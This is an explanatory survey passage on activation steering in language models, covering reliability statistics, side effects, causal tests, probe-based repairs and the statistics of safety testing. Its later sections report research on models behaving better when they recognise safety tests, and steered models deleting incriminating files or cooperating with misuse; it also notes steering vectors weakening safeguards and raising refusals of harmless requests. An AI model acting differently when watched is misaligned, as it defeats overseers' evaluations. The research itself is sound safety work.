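Researchers measure how reliably steering works from case to case by the share of questions with a negative effect size. In the example, the mean effect size is 1.0, but 33% of questions have a negative effect size.

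### Vectors that push the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study the reliability of steering systematically, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested contrastive activation addition, which steers a model using the mean difference in activations between paired examples, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they tried seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the scores. A positive slope means that more steering produces more of the target behaviour. The slopes varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half of the questions had negative slopes.

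Part of the variation came from whether the desired answer was labelled A or B. The model was easier to steer towards A on a set about self-awareness, and towards B on a set about accepting correction. This bias appeared even though the desired answer was A and B equally often in the training examples, so balancing the examples doesn't remove it.

The same sets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models tested, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Steering vectors usually still worked when the researchers changed the system prompt or the user's prompt, but less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a drawback because engineers often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

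### Predicting which behaviours can be steered

Braun looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations used to make the vectors. Using Llama 2 7B, he built a vector for each of 36 behaviours from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering pushed about a third of all cases the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least.

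One predictor was how well the training differences agree. Braun measured this as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. In the last section's example, the differences (0.8, 1.2) and (0.4, 0.4) gave the vector (0.6, 0.8), and their agreement with it is 0.99. The differences (2, 0) and (−0.8, 1.6) average to the same vector, but their agreement with it is only 0.52, so it describes neither pair well.

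Differences that point in different directions also partly cancel out. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones.

The other predictor was separation. To measure it, Braun projected the examples with and without the behaviour onto the vector's direction and computed

*d*′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √((variance⁺ + variance⁻) / 2)

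If the group means are 3 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, *d*′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, *d*′ is 1, and a threshold halfway between the means puts about 31% of the examples in the wrong group, assuming both groups follow a bell curve.

Both predictors correlated significantly with the average effect size and with the share of cases pushed the wrong way. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) measured such correlations for newer models, testing 38 sets of questions on six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Steerability correlated with separation at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model, and with agreement among the differences at 0.63 to 0.82. They measured separation as the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance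 within the two groups.

These correlations are high enough to be useful for screening vectors before testing them. Separation had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability across all the models, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. Controlling for differences between datasets only lowered the correlation to 0.74.

To find out why separation matters, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known true direction and added other features as noise. When separation was better, the computed vector tended to match the true direction more closely (rank correlation 0.91). Good separation is therefore probably a sign that the vector computed from the training examples points in the right direction.

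Newer models are therefore easy to steer on much the same behaviours as Llama 2. It is less clear whether steering works more reliably in them, because Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how the average score changes with steering strength, and that average can rise while many cases get worse, as in the table of six questions.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relationship between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B (correlation −0.045). But they measured separation as the difference between the groups without dividing by the spread, so the two cases with *d*′ values of 4 and 1 would count as equally well separated. They also judged success by how strongly a trait appeared in written answers, rather than by how much steering changed the score. Their result is still a reason to be careful about applying the predictors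 outside multiple-choice tests.

### Choosing the strength

Weak steering may have no visible effect, while strong steering can ruin the text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived how this trade-off works in a simplified language model and tested the results on eleven real ones. As the strength α increases, the probability of the target concept mostly follows an S-curve, with a steep rise between two flatter parts. For small strengths, the loss in predicting ordinary text increases by about

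*c*α²

where *c* depends on the model and the vector. Doubling a weak strength therefore roughly quadruples the damage. The loss has no linear term, so very weak steering costs almost nothing, but the theory predicts at least some damage at any strength other than zero.

At very high strengths the loss levels off because the output barely depends on the prompt. The model rescales each hidden state to a standard size before computing the logits. Suppose an engineer adds the direction (0.6, 0.8) with a strength of 100 to the hidden states (1, 2) and (0.5, 0.25), which come from two different prompts. The states become (61, 82) and (60.5, 80.25), and after rescaling to length 1 both are about (0.60, 0.80), so the two prompts give nearly the same logits. When the researchers steered models towards joy with a strength of 200, the most probable next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter".

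Steering strengths can't be compared directly between studies because the vectors differ in length. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), text from Qwen3.5-27B broke down at much lower strengths. All 313 answers were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 were at 3, and only four at 5.

The trait itself can also fade when steering is too strong. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that most traits peaked at low or moderate strengths and then declined. This decline doesn't necessarily contradict the S-curve, because a judge can't recognise optimism in repeated words or punctuation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw similar departures from the curve when punctuation became the most probable next token.

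Across all of Bas and Novak's trials, steered responses averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence and 44 for relevance to the question, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted responses. How well steering produced the intended behaviour depended heavily on the behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 91 and prompting the same model scored 88. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51 and prompting scored 89. A vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but it seems much less able to supply the facts of a person's life.

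Newer results show that steering towards some targets can work well with little loss of fluency. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) tests steering towards seven styles of question. The match with the target style increased with steering strength for all seven and peaked above 0.9 for four. For most styles, fluency fell only at large strengths, after the match had already improved. Steering matched the target better than prompting did for five of the seven styles, whereas in AxBench prompting clearly outperformed steering.

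Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that engineers first find the highest steering strength at which the text doesn't clearly break down. Within that range, they then pick the strength that produces the most of the target concept while keeping the prediction loss below a set limit. The best strength also varies with the prompt, so one fixed value will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

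### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering also changes behaviours that nobody intended to change, even when the text remains fluent. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured this for 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. For each behaviour they could steer, they chose a range of strengths that kept the text fluent. They generated answers at five strengths, and a language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

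On average, steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 of the 66 others, depending on the model. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 points when the researchers steered in random directions. The strongest side effects in the smaller Gemma model exceeded one point. Steering this model to show more initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering it to detect harmful intent affected nine.

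One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Vectors that made the model take more initiative also tended to make it explain more and write less concisely, and vice versa. But response length alone explained at most 19% of the side effects.

The similarity between two steering vectors' directions is a poor predictor of how steering one behaviour will affect the other. The best similarity measure explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity predicts poorly because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered, while the side effects often differ. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like these.

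Ong and colleagues forecast side effects in another way, using only unsteered text. They learn a matrix *W* that predicts how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later, and train a probe *r* for each behaviour at that later layer. For a steering vector *v*, the forecast is

(*Wv*) · *r*

If *Wv* is (0.5, −0.2) and the probe for politeness has weights (0.2, 1.0), the forecast is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so politeness should fall. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast direction was correct 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction was correct 50% to 58% of the time.

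Engineers can use the forecasts to choose which behaviours to test, but they still need to run the tests. The scores also depend on the language model used as the judge. A second model largely agreed with it, but human ratings gave the same ordering for only four of 15 important behaviours.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked at side effects on established safety tests. They compared five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and summarised the side effects as

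√(average of (score after − score before)²)

Squaring the changes prevents a rise in one score from cancelling a fall in another. With changes of +3 and −4 percentage points, the plain average is −0.5, but this measure is 3.5.

Steering changed reasoning scores by less than two points. Scores for social behaviours such as flattery, and for moral and political judgements, changed by more than ten points in Llama-3.1-8B and about five in the other two models. Steering to reduce hallucinations moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. Steering against bias changed how often two of the models hallucinated.

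The small effect on reasoning depends partly on how Siu and colleagues chose their vectors. They rejected any setting that changed the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled.

Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering vectors change how often attempts to get around a model's safety training succeed, and that the effect grows with model size. The vectors also make the model refuse harmless requests more often. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), even a vector for shorter answers weakened safeguards. A developer therefore has to repeat the safety tests after adding a vector, however harmless its purpose.

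### Steering only when needed

Conditional steering reduces side effects by leaving most inputs unsteered. In the version Siu and colleagues tested, the system compares the prompt's activations with a stored direction and steers only if the cosine similarity passes a threshold. For hallucinations, this was usually the most effective setting and added only minor side effects. It worked less well for bias, because the test prompts resembled ordinary instructions and the system often steered when it should not have. Some serious side effects also remained. For example, conditionally steering Llama-3.1-8B against one kind of hallucination still made it more biased.

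The system can also decide separately for each token. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, change a hidden state *h* only if its projection onto the direction *v* is below a threshold *m*. One of their methods moves the projection to a target *s*:

*h* + (*s* − *v* · *h*)*v*

The other mirrors it across the threshold:

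*h* + 2(*m* − *v* · *h*)*v*

Here are the resulting projections for three tokens, with a threshold of 2.5 and a target of 3. Capping from below is included for comparison.

| Method | Projection of 3.2 | Projection of 2.2 | Projection of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed 1 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Cap | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Move to target | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Mirror | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The fixed addition changes a token that was already fine and corrects the worst one too little. The other methods don't change the token that was already fine.

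Herbster and colleagues tested fixed addition and their two methods, mirroring and moving to a target, on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B. In one test, they prompted the model to hide a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. All three methods made the answers considerably more honest while keeping them coherent. But fixed addition lowered Llama's scores on three tests of general ability and caused the most repetition in long conversations. Moving to a target also harmed Llama's general ability when steering for honesty, because many ordinary texts fell below or near the threshold. Mirroring preserved general ability best.

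The honesty vector also worked outside the tests it was made for. On the MASK benchmark, it raised Llama's honesty score from 54% to 81% with a target and to 76% with mirroring. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice lowered the score to 46%, and the same vector then raised it to 79% with a target and 75% with mirroring. These are averages, so some answers may have become less honest.

For capping itself, the best evidence is still the drop in harmful role-play replies in the Assistant Axis experiment.

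### Improving the vector

Another approach is to remove the harmful part of a vector before using it. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, a small correction to the vectors reduced the harm to safeguards, often leaving them stronger than in the unsteered model, and kept the intended effect. For the vector that shortened answers, removing a single direction worked best. In the older study of safety pitfalls, however, removing the part of the vector related to refusal only partly restored the safeguards. Ong and colleagues also found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusals, so a low similarity does not prove that a vector is safe.

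Better training pairs are of limited help. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares vectors made from seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no kind of prompt was clearly best. Steering still moved 29% to 43% of cases the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt.

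Bas and Novak found that vectors made from more examples could be used at higher strengths before output quality collapsed. But in Braun's tests, about 150 pairs of examples were enough to determine the direction for most behaviours, so collecting thousands would probably change little.

Braun concludes that behaviours whose training differences point in different directions need more flexible methods, such as steering in a direction that depends on the hidden state. His evidence shows that a single vector fails for these behaviours, but he hasn't shown that a more flexible method would work. Such a method could also fit accidental patterns in its training pairs, as a larger probe can.

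Braun trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 4,096 activations each, and it separated those same examples almost perfectly, even for the least steerable behaviours. This is little evidence that a better steering direction exists, because with so many activations, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of that size, even if their labels are random.

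## Steering as a causal test and as a repair

A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain some information, but the model may never use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network in which this is easy to see. It copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

- The carrier unit holds *x* and has a weight of 1 in the output.
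- The spare unit also holds *x*, but its weight in the output is 0.
- The idle unit is always 0, although its weight in the output is 2.

A probe could read *x* perfectly from the spare unit, but setting that unit to another value does not affect the output. Changing the carrier unit from 1 to 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. Steering is the equivalent test for a language model. If moving the hidden states along a supposed truth direction makes false answers true, the model probably uses something along that direction when it answers.

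### Controls

Behaviour can also change after steering for other reasons, so the test needs controls:

- A no-change run adds a vector of length zero. Any difference from the ordinary model must then come from a bug or from rounding.
- A random direction of equal size shows how much any push of that strength would have done.
- Cases the model already gets right show whether steering corrects errors or merely changes answers.

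Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. Steering corrects 20 of the 50 errors but makes 10 of the right answers wrong, for a net gain of 10 answers. A random direction corrects 8 errors, so steering in almost any direction would have made about 8 of the 20 corrections.

### How much depends on the labelled direction

"Equal size" usually means equal length, but two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead adjust the strength of every vector until all of them disturb the model equally on unrelated prompts. They measure the disturbance by the KL divergence,

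Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* without steering and *q*ᵢ its probability with steering. It is zero if nothing changes. If steering moved the toy pedestrian detector's probabilities from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27, it would be 0.07.

The most closely examined vector was meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. On 128 two-choice questions, it raised the logit difference in favour of the desired answer by an average of 4.23. The average rise across 320 random directions was 1.12, or 26.5% as much, so roughly a quarter of the effect does not depend on the particular direction chosen. Still, none of the 320 raised the logit difference as much as the vector did, and reversing the vector lowered it by 3.90.

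A steering vector can outperform random directions without being the model's own representation of the behaviour, because many other directions work nearly as well. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.7 had 91%. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular to the vector, so the usual control almost never tests directions this similar to it.

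Luo and colleagues also tried a stricter comparison, randomly flipping the signs of the training pairs' differences before averaging them again. This should remove the behaviour but keep everything else about the construction. Four of the 320 resulting directions beat the real vector, so it failed the standard they had set in advance.

But flipping signs often leaves much of the original direction in place. In the earlier example, the differences (0.8, 1.2) and (0.4, 0.4) gave the vector (0.6, 0.8). Flipping the sign of the smaller difference gives an average of (0.2, 0.4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original. In the experiment, a quarter of the flipped directions had similarities above 0.5, and the four that beat the original vector had similarities of 0.80 to 0.93. Losing to directions this similar is weak evidence against the vector. A vector that switches from English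 to French did meet the full standard in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Steering did worse on the check of cases that were already right. The researchers wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who had the fact wrong and one with a user who had it right. They tested two models, each with two scoring methods. Steering raised the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, so a test with only mistaken users would have counted four successes. But in three of the four it lowered the score when the user was right. Those vectors seem to make the model contradict people, whatever the facts.

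### Right answers through an unused pathway

An intervention can also have exactly the expected effect through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Activation patching gives a hidden state *h* the projection that another input's hidden state *h*′ has onto a direction *v* of length 1:

*h* + (*v* · *h*′ − *v* · *h*)*v*

Suppose an engineer chooses a direction in the tiny network that combines the spare and idle units equally, and patches along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

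| | Spare | Idle | Carrier | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The network now gives the output it would give for an input of 5, so the direction appears to carry *x*, even though the carrier unit still holds 1. The patch produced this output by switching on the idle unit, which is never active in normal operation. This was possible because the spare unit differs between the two inputs.

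Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the small network in one of the middle layers contributes little to this task. Gradient descent still found a direction in that network's activations that affected the answer. Patching this direction from a sentence with the names in the other order cut the right name's logit advantage by 47%, while patching all of the small network's activations slightly increased it. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the cut shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the hidden state passed the same check, as its cut fell only from 141% to 128%.

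They also show that such a patch is nearly equivalent to a ROME edit. This may explain why engineers can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it, since the edit can switch on an idle pathway.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It applies the check to the carrier unit, which everyone agrees is the correct direction in the tiny network. Removing the part of that direction that can't affect the output reduced the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the correct direction fails the check too.

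That number depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If it is scaled back to length 1, the patch gives 5 again, but the same calculation also gives 5 for the misleading direction. Either way, the check can't tell the two directions apart here, because only one direction affects the output of a network with a single output. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the directions' roles.

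The dispute about GPT-2 is harder to settle. Wu and colleagues point out that the suspicious patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and read this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several parts of a model often share a signal, so a part that moves the logits halfway matters even if it can't change the answer by itself. I find this reply more convincing for the toy network than for GPT-2, where the check did distinguish a direction that works from one that mostly doesn't.

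Later work examined how often this happens, rather than whether it can. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often produce hidden states that don't occur naturally, which can activate hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and switching them off shows which interventions relied on them.

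Among interventions that produced the expected answer, distance from natural hidden states was a poor way to identify those that used a planted pathway, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.62. Liu and Chen did better by limiting every later unit to its range in natural runs with the same output, much as Ranger clips activations, and measuring how much of the decision disappeared. Their method's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed single units outside their ranges, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when only the combination of values was unusual.

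In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the share reached about 30% on one task, but only for interventions that the researchers had barred from using the genuine direction. Ordinary interventions therefore seem fairly safe from this problem, although the check misses pathways whose units all stay within range. Directions found by optimisation deserve more suspicion, because on one task with planted pathways, 81% to 100% of their successes came mainly through pathways that pushed units out of range.

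### Repairing an answer with the probe's reading

If a model's hidden state contains the right answer but its output is wrong, steering towards the right answer might repair the output. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tests this on an artificial task. Each prompt lists eight noun-action pairs, such as "pilot: sign" and "clerk: archive", followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The pairs are new in every prompt, so the model can't recall the answer from training. Cheang and colleagues explain many probe results by such recall.

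The researchers trained a probe for each of 16 open models, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, to read the action from the hidden state at the end of the question. On prompts the model got wrong, the probe identified the right action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight actions at random. The highest figure was 65%, for OPT-1.3B. Two models made too few errors to include.

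The probe might have been detecting which actions appeared in the prompt, or which came last. To rule this out, the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. The probe's output changed to match the question more often than chance in 15 of the 16 models.

A probe that is often right when the model is wrong can help detect errors, but its confidence alone can't. If the probe's confidence in "archive" is 90%, it stays 90% whether the model answers "archive" or "sign". Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore make the confidence positive when the probe and model agree and negative when they disagree, which gives scores of 0.9 and −0.9 in this example. The signed score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence (95% confidence interval 0.036 to 0.126), while the probe's unsigned confidence gained only 0.003. The signed score's AUROC was also 0.025 higher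 than that of the model's output entropy, which needs no probe, but this difference could be due to chance.

The repair uses the same disagreement:

1. From training prompts, compute the average hidden state *μ* for each action.
2. On a new prompt, compare the probe's choice with the model's answer, and do nothing if they agree.
3. If they disagree, add a vector half as long as the hidden state, pointing from the average for the model's answer to the average for the probe's choice.

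In symbols, the new hidden state is

*h* + 0.5 ‖*h*‖ (*μ*ₚ − *μ*ₘ) / ‖*μ*ₚ − *μ*ₘ‖

where *p* is the probe's choice and *m* the model's answer. Nobody has to know the right answer to the new prompt. The researchers tried this on eight models, with six pairs per prompt and 256 tokens of code-like text before the question. The last three columns show the share of errors corrected by the repair, by a random direction of the same length, and by steering towards the correct answer.

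| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers kept | Repair | Random | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 93% | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 79% | 65% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 89% | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 79% | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 64% | 31% | 5% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 86% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
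| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 97% | 38% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 94% | 52% | 18% | 100% |

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 0.168 on average (interval 0.066 to 0.280). The random direction corrected far fewer errors, so the gain depends on the vector's direction and not just its magnitude.

The repair also turns right answers into wrong ones whenever the probe is wrong about them. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 36% of its right answers and gained overall only because it had so many errors to correct. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would fall to about 57%. Anyone using the repair therefore needs to know what share of errors it corrects and what share of right answers it spoils in their model.

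The repair failed on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B for a different reason. Steering towards the correct answer fixed only 18% of its errors, so the hidden state at the chosen layer has little effect on its answers, and a better probe would hardly help. A second implementation, which used one fixed setting instead of tuning the layer and strength for each model, had the same problem on four small models outside the Pythia family. The repair corrected at most 19% of their errors, and steering towards the correct answer corrected 13% to 38%. The probe did little better than the baseline when a later instruction in the prompt changed one of the pairs.

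The researchers also tried writing the probe's reading into the prompt as a reminder. This raised accuracy by an average of 0.205 in six models, and by 0.407 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. I would treat the 0.407 figure with caution because the probe matched the question only 21% of the time for this model in the main experiment, which seems too low to produce such a gain. The researchers also didn't keep records of individual prompts.

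Ravulapalli and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 that reached the opposite conclusion. Roy and colleagues could detect hallucinations from activations but not correct them by steering, and Basu and colleagues failed similarly on a clinical task. One difference is that *Legible Failures* computes a new target for each prompt, whereas the usual approach applies one general direction to all of them. A general truth direction can't specify which of eight actions the model should name. Steering may also have failed to correct some hallucinations because the model lacked the relevant knowledge, but this probably doesn't explain the clinical failures, since the title of Basu and colleagues' paper refers to "near-perfect internal representations". Nobody has yet tried the repair on the tasks where steering failed, so it has been shown to work only for one-word answers that are present in the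 prompt.

### Suppressing a model's sense of being tested

Developers also use steering to test whether a model behaves well in safety tests partly because it recognises them. Such a model may behave worse in real use. Developers can look for directions that represent this recognition, subtract them from the hidden states, and repeat the test.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. The main test gave the model chances to act unethically, such as by deleting incriminating files during a gap in logging. The unsteered model never did. Suppressing any of the chosen directions made the model mention being tested less often, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misaligned actions, to at most 8% or 9%. For most directions, the rate was between 1% and 5% or zero.

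As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random sparse autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the original steering vectors. The random features reduced mentions of testing by less than those vectors did and caused no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model isn't enough to make it misbehave. For comparison, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without steering.

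The effect of suppression varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the model always mentioned that it might be in a test, and suppression raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent. In scenarios about financial crime, it mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and misaligned actions stayed at zero. An earlier version of the model from the same training run was more sensitive to suppression, and in some cases misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4 had. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests accounted for some, but not all, of the improvement during training.

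Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without steering, a question raised by Makelov and colleagues' argument. Among the earlier version's replies that didn't mention testing, the features' natural activity predicted misaligned behaviour better than chance, but only weakly. The features probably play some part in normal operation but explain little of the variation in misaligned behaviour.

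The effects have varied in later models, and in one, suppression increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in recent predecessors. In Claude Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, according to the system card as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Hugo Bowne-Anderson's summary, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports the same two increases for Claude Mythos Preview, but adds that the steered model still misbehaved less than the unsteered Opus 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

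Outsiders can examine such directions in open models. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built one for each of six models. They used a method from Hua and colleagues (2025), which takes the mean difference over 16 pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At the best layer, the direction separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But it hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested, with correlations below 0.19. Steering towards the test side still increased these mentions by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So steering along a direction can cause a behaviour even if the direction does little to predict when the behaviour occurs naturally.

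Such directions may also not be specific to testing. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy-related features raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming-related features.

A steered model also differs from the one users will get, in ways that could make it look worse or better. In the file-deletion scenario, the steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 deleted the files without the written reasoning that usually comes before such actions. Anthropic suggests that steering may have degraded its reasoning, in which case the ordinary model would be less likely to do the same. Suspicion may also help a model recognise misuse. A request that looks fake deserves caution even when it comes from a real user, and suppressing that caution removes a safeguard the deployed model would still have.

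The opposite error is possible if steering only partly suppresses the model's awareness of being tested. Mowshowitz notes that for Opus 4.6, steering made the model mention tests less often but had much less effect on awareness it didn't put into words. A model that stops mentioning the test may still recognise it, and its good behaviour under steering would then be weak evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real.

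## What these methods can prove about a system

A monitor can do very well in tests and still give weak support to a claim of safety, because the harm it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests to a language model is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A million requests then divide up like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
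| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

The monitor raises about 10,100 alarms, and 95 of them, just under 1%, are real.

If a reviewer spends three minutes on each alarm, checking the alarms from a million requests takes about 505 hours and turns up a real case about every five hours. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may start dismissing every alarm, and each real case they dismiss adds to the five that the monitor missed. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

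A claim of safety depends on how many harmful requests the monitor misses. If every alarm stops a request, a monitor that catches 95% of harmful requests cuts the number that get through from 100 per million to 5. But the 95% is an estimate. If engineers measured it by catching 95 of 100 harmful examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, which means 2 to 11 misses per million requests. The number of misses also grows with the number of attacks, which the monitor's error rates don't measure.

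### What a run without failures shows

Often a test finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, puts the bound at 13.9% after 20 failure-free trials and 5.8% after 50. SMIRK braked promptly in all 25 of its simulated scenarios, but even if those had been drawn at random from real traffic, it could still brake late in up to 11% of cases.

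Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful reply to 520 harmful prompts, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. Kaur also calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. It cuts the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of almost 14, but it cuts the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3.

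A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones needs far fewer trials. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts in the 0.1% example. Tests from inside a model could help. For instance, suppressing a model's sense of being tested makes it more informative to find no misbehaviour, if an unsafe model would then misbehave much more often than a safe one.

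All these figures assume that the trials are independent and run under the conditions of use. Robot trials can share an operator or a setup, and ten attempts at one task are not ten independent tasks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that some of the near-zero results AI developers report include repeated attempts, and some omit the number of trials, without which a result of "0%" gives no bound on the true rate.

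### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities require some failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years with one copy of the system. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years. Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

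Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should expect next. For someone who starts with no opinion about a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. To have a 50% chance of running a billion more hours without failure, it needs a record of a billion hours without failure.

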